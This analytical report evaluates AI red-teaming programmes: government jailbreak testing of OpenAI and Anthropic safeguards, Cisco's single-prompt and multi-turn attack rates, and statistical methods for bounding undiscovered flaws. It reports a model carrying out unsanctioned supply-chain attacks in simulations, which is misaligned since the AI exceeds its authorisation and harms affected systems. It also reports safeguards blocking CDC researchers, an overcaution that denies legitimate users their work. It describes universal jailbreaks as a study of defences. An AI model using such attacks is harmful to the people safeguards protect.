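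Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. This led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining the classifiers that screen conversations. It did not say how many of the reports it had fully resolved.

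Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives five examples of weaknesses that the American and British teams found in Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The teams found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched one group of vulnerabilities and improved detection in response to two other findings. It restructured the safeguards in response to a fourth, because patching that single attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. The fifth was a powerful attack the testers had developed with automated tools, which Anthropic was still using to improve the safeguards when it published the post. The post gives no repair times or retest results.

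These accounts are good evidence that government testers found serious flaws and that the companies fixed at least some of them. But the companies chose which examples to publish, and they would be unlikely to publicise a flaw that nobody could fix. NIST credited the improvements to CAISI's research with the UK institute, but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute did the same. Neither statement provides an independent list of the flaws testers found and which ones remained unfixed.

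OpenAI made its 2025 repair faster than it responded to an earlier case that Feffer and colleagues described. In that case, researchers told OpenAI about an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data, and the company made changes only after they published their paper 90 days later. The comparison makes the 2025 repair look somewhat better than it should, because that repair involved ordinary software flaws.

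OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations spent more than a month attacking the model's safeguards, and that the company mitigated all of their findings before launch. OpenAI says only that it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks the UK institute reported, so some may have remained.

### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute measures resistance by timing how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives four comparisons.

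| Comparison | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with published weights against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

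In the first comparison, the experts defeated the earlier system using a publicly known weakness, but had to develop a new and complex attack for the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called the difference a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

That description may be too generous. The institute compared two leading systems but did not name them or say that the same company made both. If different companies made them, part of the gap could reflect one company's better defences. The second comparison shows that two companies can differ tenfold at about the same time. Seven hours is also only a day's work for an expert, and once someone shares an attack, others can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

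The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A successful jailbreak shows only that the model complied, and its answer may have been inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use. The timings also don't account for the risk of getting caught. By the end of the 2025 work with OpenAI, developing a universal attack on the biological safeguards set off so many alerts that the company would probably have banned a real attacker. OpenAI had switched off bans for the institute's testers so they could continue.

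The institute attributed the gains to additional safeguards, including safety training, real-time monitoring and greater efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's staff, also credited investment in engineering. Greater capability alone did not make models much safer. In a public competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Red teaming probably contributed, because engineers need to know which weaknesses to work on, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of spending on defences.

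Results from 2026 suggest that the gains did not carry over evenly to cyber misuse. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, although OpenAI improved the system in response to its findings. Some of these jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Its experts could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the safety monitor's reasoning, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

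OpenAI's own retest gave a better result. The company's strongest automated attack succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before it added further safeguards, and on none afterwards. This shows that the safeguards stopped that attack, but the institute's rounds were a harder test because each one could include an attack that OpenAI had not seen.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, improved further, refusing 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. It credits the improvement to new training techniques, and red teaming may have supplied some of the training examples.

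A model that improves in this respect can get worse in another. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute's record is also incomplete. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release.

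### Cisco's tests of 15 models

Cisco's researchers measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded against 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, and the longer conversations between 7.9% and 88.3%.

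| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite had the best result of all 15 models over several turns, but a buyer who looked only at single prompts would judge it about as poor as Grok. Grok's rate over several turns fell from 88.3% to 43.5% with its reasoning mode on, so a test report that leaves out the setting could badly mislead a buyer.

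Cisco's figures are compatible with the UK institute's, because a model can be easy to break on lightly defended subjects and still take an expert many hours to break on biology. The failures in Cisco's single-prompt tests were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* connects the 8% to 88% range with biological weapons, but the tests covered a much wider set of harms. Cisco's team did obtain information about such weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that The Next Web summarises.

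The sample is too small for close comparisons. If Cisco divided the conversations equally, each model had about 97. Chance alone could easily produce the five-point gap between the two Claude models, so the gap is not good evidence that the newer one was less safe. Cisco also sells the kind of defence its researchers recommend, which sits outside the model.

Cisco did not test any model both before and after a red team's repairs, so its results can't show how much the repairs helped. But every model still failed to resist attacks some of the time, nearly three years after four of the five companies had promised the White House that they would red-team their models.

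### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of 1,000 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same limit.

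If users of a popular product made a million similar attempts, a bound of 0.3% would still allow up to about 3,000 to succeed. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need roughly three million attempts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are more independent than they are in most tests. If the 1,000 prompts were 50 rewordings of each of 20 ideas, and the rewordings of an idea nearly always failed together, the team would have made closer to 20 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be about 14%.

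The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, so a real attacker can do better than it suggests. An attacker who adapts can drop approaches that fail and concentrate on the model's weakest subject, so the chance of success rises as the attempts continue. In Cisco's results for GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 2.7% for a single prompt to 24.7% over several turns, which gives some idea of the difference. Software can also do some of this work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

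A programme should therefore report an adaptive team's effort as well as the number of attempts. Readers learn more about what a determined attacker could do from "Four experts with full documentation found no universal jailbreak in 200 hours" than from a count of 1,000 failed attacks drawn from a fixed list. The institute found in a November 2026 case study that the choice of attacks can also distort tests of the monitors that watch a model's behaviour.

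### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams that search the same system separately can estimate how many flaws they both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the system, the system has 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 flaws. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unseen.

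That figure will be too low if the teams share blind spots. Suppose the system has another 50 flaws that appear only in Vietnamese, which nobody on either team speaks. The teams would still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common, and estimate a total of 100, but the true total would be 150, with 92 unseen. A milder version of the problem arises whenever some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, so the large overlap makes their search look thorough, and the difficult flaws hardly affect the estimate.

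The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the subjects between them, they will find few of the same flaws even if together they find nearly all of them. Graders can cause the same error by counting two descriptions of one flaw as different flaws. An overlap of 12 is also small, so even if all the assumptions held, the true total could plausibly be from about 65 to 130.

The method is still useful for deciding whether to continue testing. An estimate of 42 unseen flaws is a good reason to hire a third team with different languages and skills. Two similar teams could miss the same flaws, though, so an estimate of zero would not be a good reason to stop.

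### Whether fewer people come to harm

None of these tests or company accounts measures harm to people. The UK institute counts experts' hours, Cisco counts successful attacks, and the companies describe repairs. Supporting the fourth claim would require comparing the number of frauds, data leaks or attacks that happened with the number that would have happened without red teaming.

Some evidence comes from real users. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration and now runs on conversations with Claude. Anthropic reported that early data suggested it worked well. Even if the classifier recognises dangerous conversations, the data don't show that it stopped anyone from building a weapon.

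The Next Web's article also reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded its model. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. The bans show that a safeguard operated, but not how many of the users intended harm or whether any who did then used another model.

Red teaming one company's product can achieve only so much. The AI Security Institute expects safeguards to delay misuse rather than prevent all of it, because a given capability costs less to build every year. In December 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Perfect safeguards on a closed model might therefore have kept a dangerous ability out of reach for only about that long. The delay would still be useful if hospitals or software companies used it to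 prepare.

Stronger safeguards can also do harm. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI concedes that the stricter cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 can hinder legitimate users. A fair assessment of red teaming would weigh these drawbacks against its benefits.

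The worst harms are also too rare for their frequency to show whether red teaming works. Ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack could mean that red teaming had worked, that other defences had worked, or that nobody capable of such an attack had tried.

### Measures a programme could publish

Feffer and colleagues asked that every red-team report state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, the fixes it led to, and any other evaluations of the same system. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card gives some of this information: the length of the outside testing, the more than 700,000 GPU-hours the company spent searching for jailbreaks automatically, and the before-and-after result for one attack. But OpenAI decided what to include, and government secrecy keeps outsiders from checking most of the rest.

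A government programme could publish the same few figures every year without revealing any attack.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Confirmed, distinct flaws per 100 tester-hours, by severity | A better team can make a safer system look worse |
| Time to fix | Median days from report to confirmed repair, and the number still open | Leaving out the open cases |
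| Failure on retest | Share of repaired flaws that new testers can exploit again | Repeating only the original attacks |
| Return of old flaws | Share of repaired flaws that reappear in the next model | Training the next model on the exact test prompts |
| Effort to defeat | Expert hours before the first universal jailbreak, with the same access each time | Testers who gain experience or better tools |
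| Needless refusals | Share of legitimate expert requests that the system blocks | Choosing only easy requests |

The number of open cases matters because the median repair time can be short even when many flaws remain unrepaired. If a developer repaired 12 of 20 flaws within a week and never repaired the other eight, its median would still be under a week, even with the open cases included.

The programme also needs to report needless refusals alongside the failure rate on retest, because a model that refused almost everything would pass. A low failure rate would be weak evidence if the same people had designed the attack, advised on the repair and run the retest, so new testers should recheck a sample of the closed cases.

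Cisco recommends that customers ask developers for success rates by type of attack with each release. It also recommends manually reviewing any model whose rates for single prompts and longer conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points, which would flag eight of the 15 models it tested. Customers would hold back a deployment if results in the most important categories worsened by three points. This last rule requires large samples, because if attacks succeed 10% of the time, reliably detecting a rise to 13% takes about 1,800 attempts on each version. With 100 attempts, officials would often block a harmless update or miss a real increase in successful attacks.

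### A study that could isolate the effect

These measures could all improve for reasons unrelated to red teaming, because developers change their models, training methods and defences between releases. An experiment could separate the effect of red teaming from the effects of these other changes.

To test the third claim, a developer would make two copies of a model and its safeguards shortly before release. A red team would attack the system for a month, and one group of engineers would use its findings to improve copy A. A second group, with the same skills, time and budget, would improve copy B by its usual methods without seeing the findings. New attackers who didn't know which copy was which would then try to defeat both. Any consistent difference in the hours they needed would be the effect of the findings. If nobody improved copy B, the study might show only that a month of extra engineering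 helps.

Half of the attackers should start with each copy, because they will learn from the first one they attack. A single pair of copies would prove little, since one unusually good engineer could decide the result. CAISI has testing agreements with five companies, so two models from each would give ten pairs. If red teaming made no difference, a split of nine to one or wider would occur by chance only about once in 50 such studies. The developer could combine both sets of improvements before release, so no customer would receive a less protected model because of the experiment. The main drawback is that the developer would need a second team of engineers for a month while it was hurrying to launch.

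The government's own AI tools offer a better chance to test the fourth claim, because data leaks and wrong advice are common enough to count. Suppose agencies have 24 tools waiting for a red team that can test only 12 in the next six months. Officials would pair tools with similar uses and numbers of users, then draw lots to decide which tool in each pair goes first. They would compare confirmed incidents during those six months in the 12 repaired tools with those in the 12 still waiting. If the waiting tools had 120 incidents and the repaired ones had 84, the 30% difference would be unlikely to be due to chance unless a few tools accounted for most of it. The design is fair to the agencies that wait, because the red team can't test every tool at once and nobody withholds a known repair.

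People outside the programme would have to count the incidents, using the same monitoring on all 24 tools. If each agency counted its own, successful testing could appear to cause harm, because an agency that has just worked with a red team will probably notice more leaks than before. A trial of this size could not measure the effect on rare catastrophes such as biological attacks, so officials would still have to judge that benefit by how long repaired safeguards withstand new attackers.
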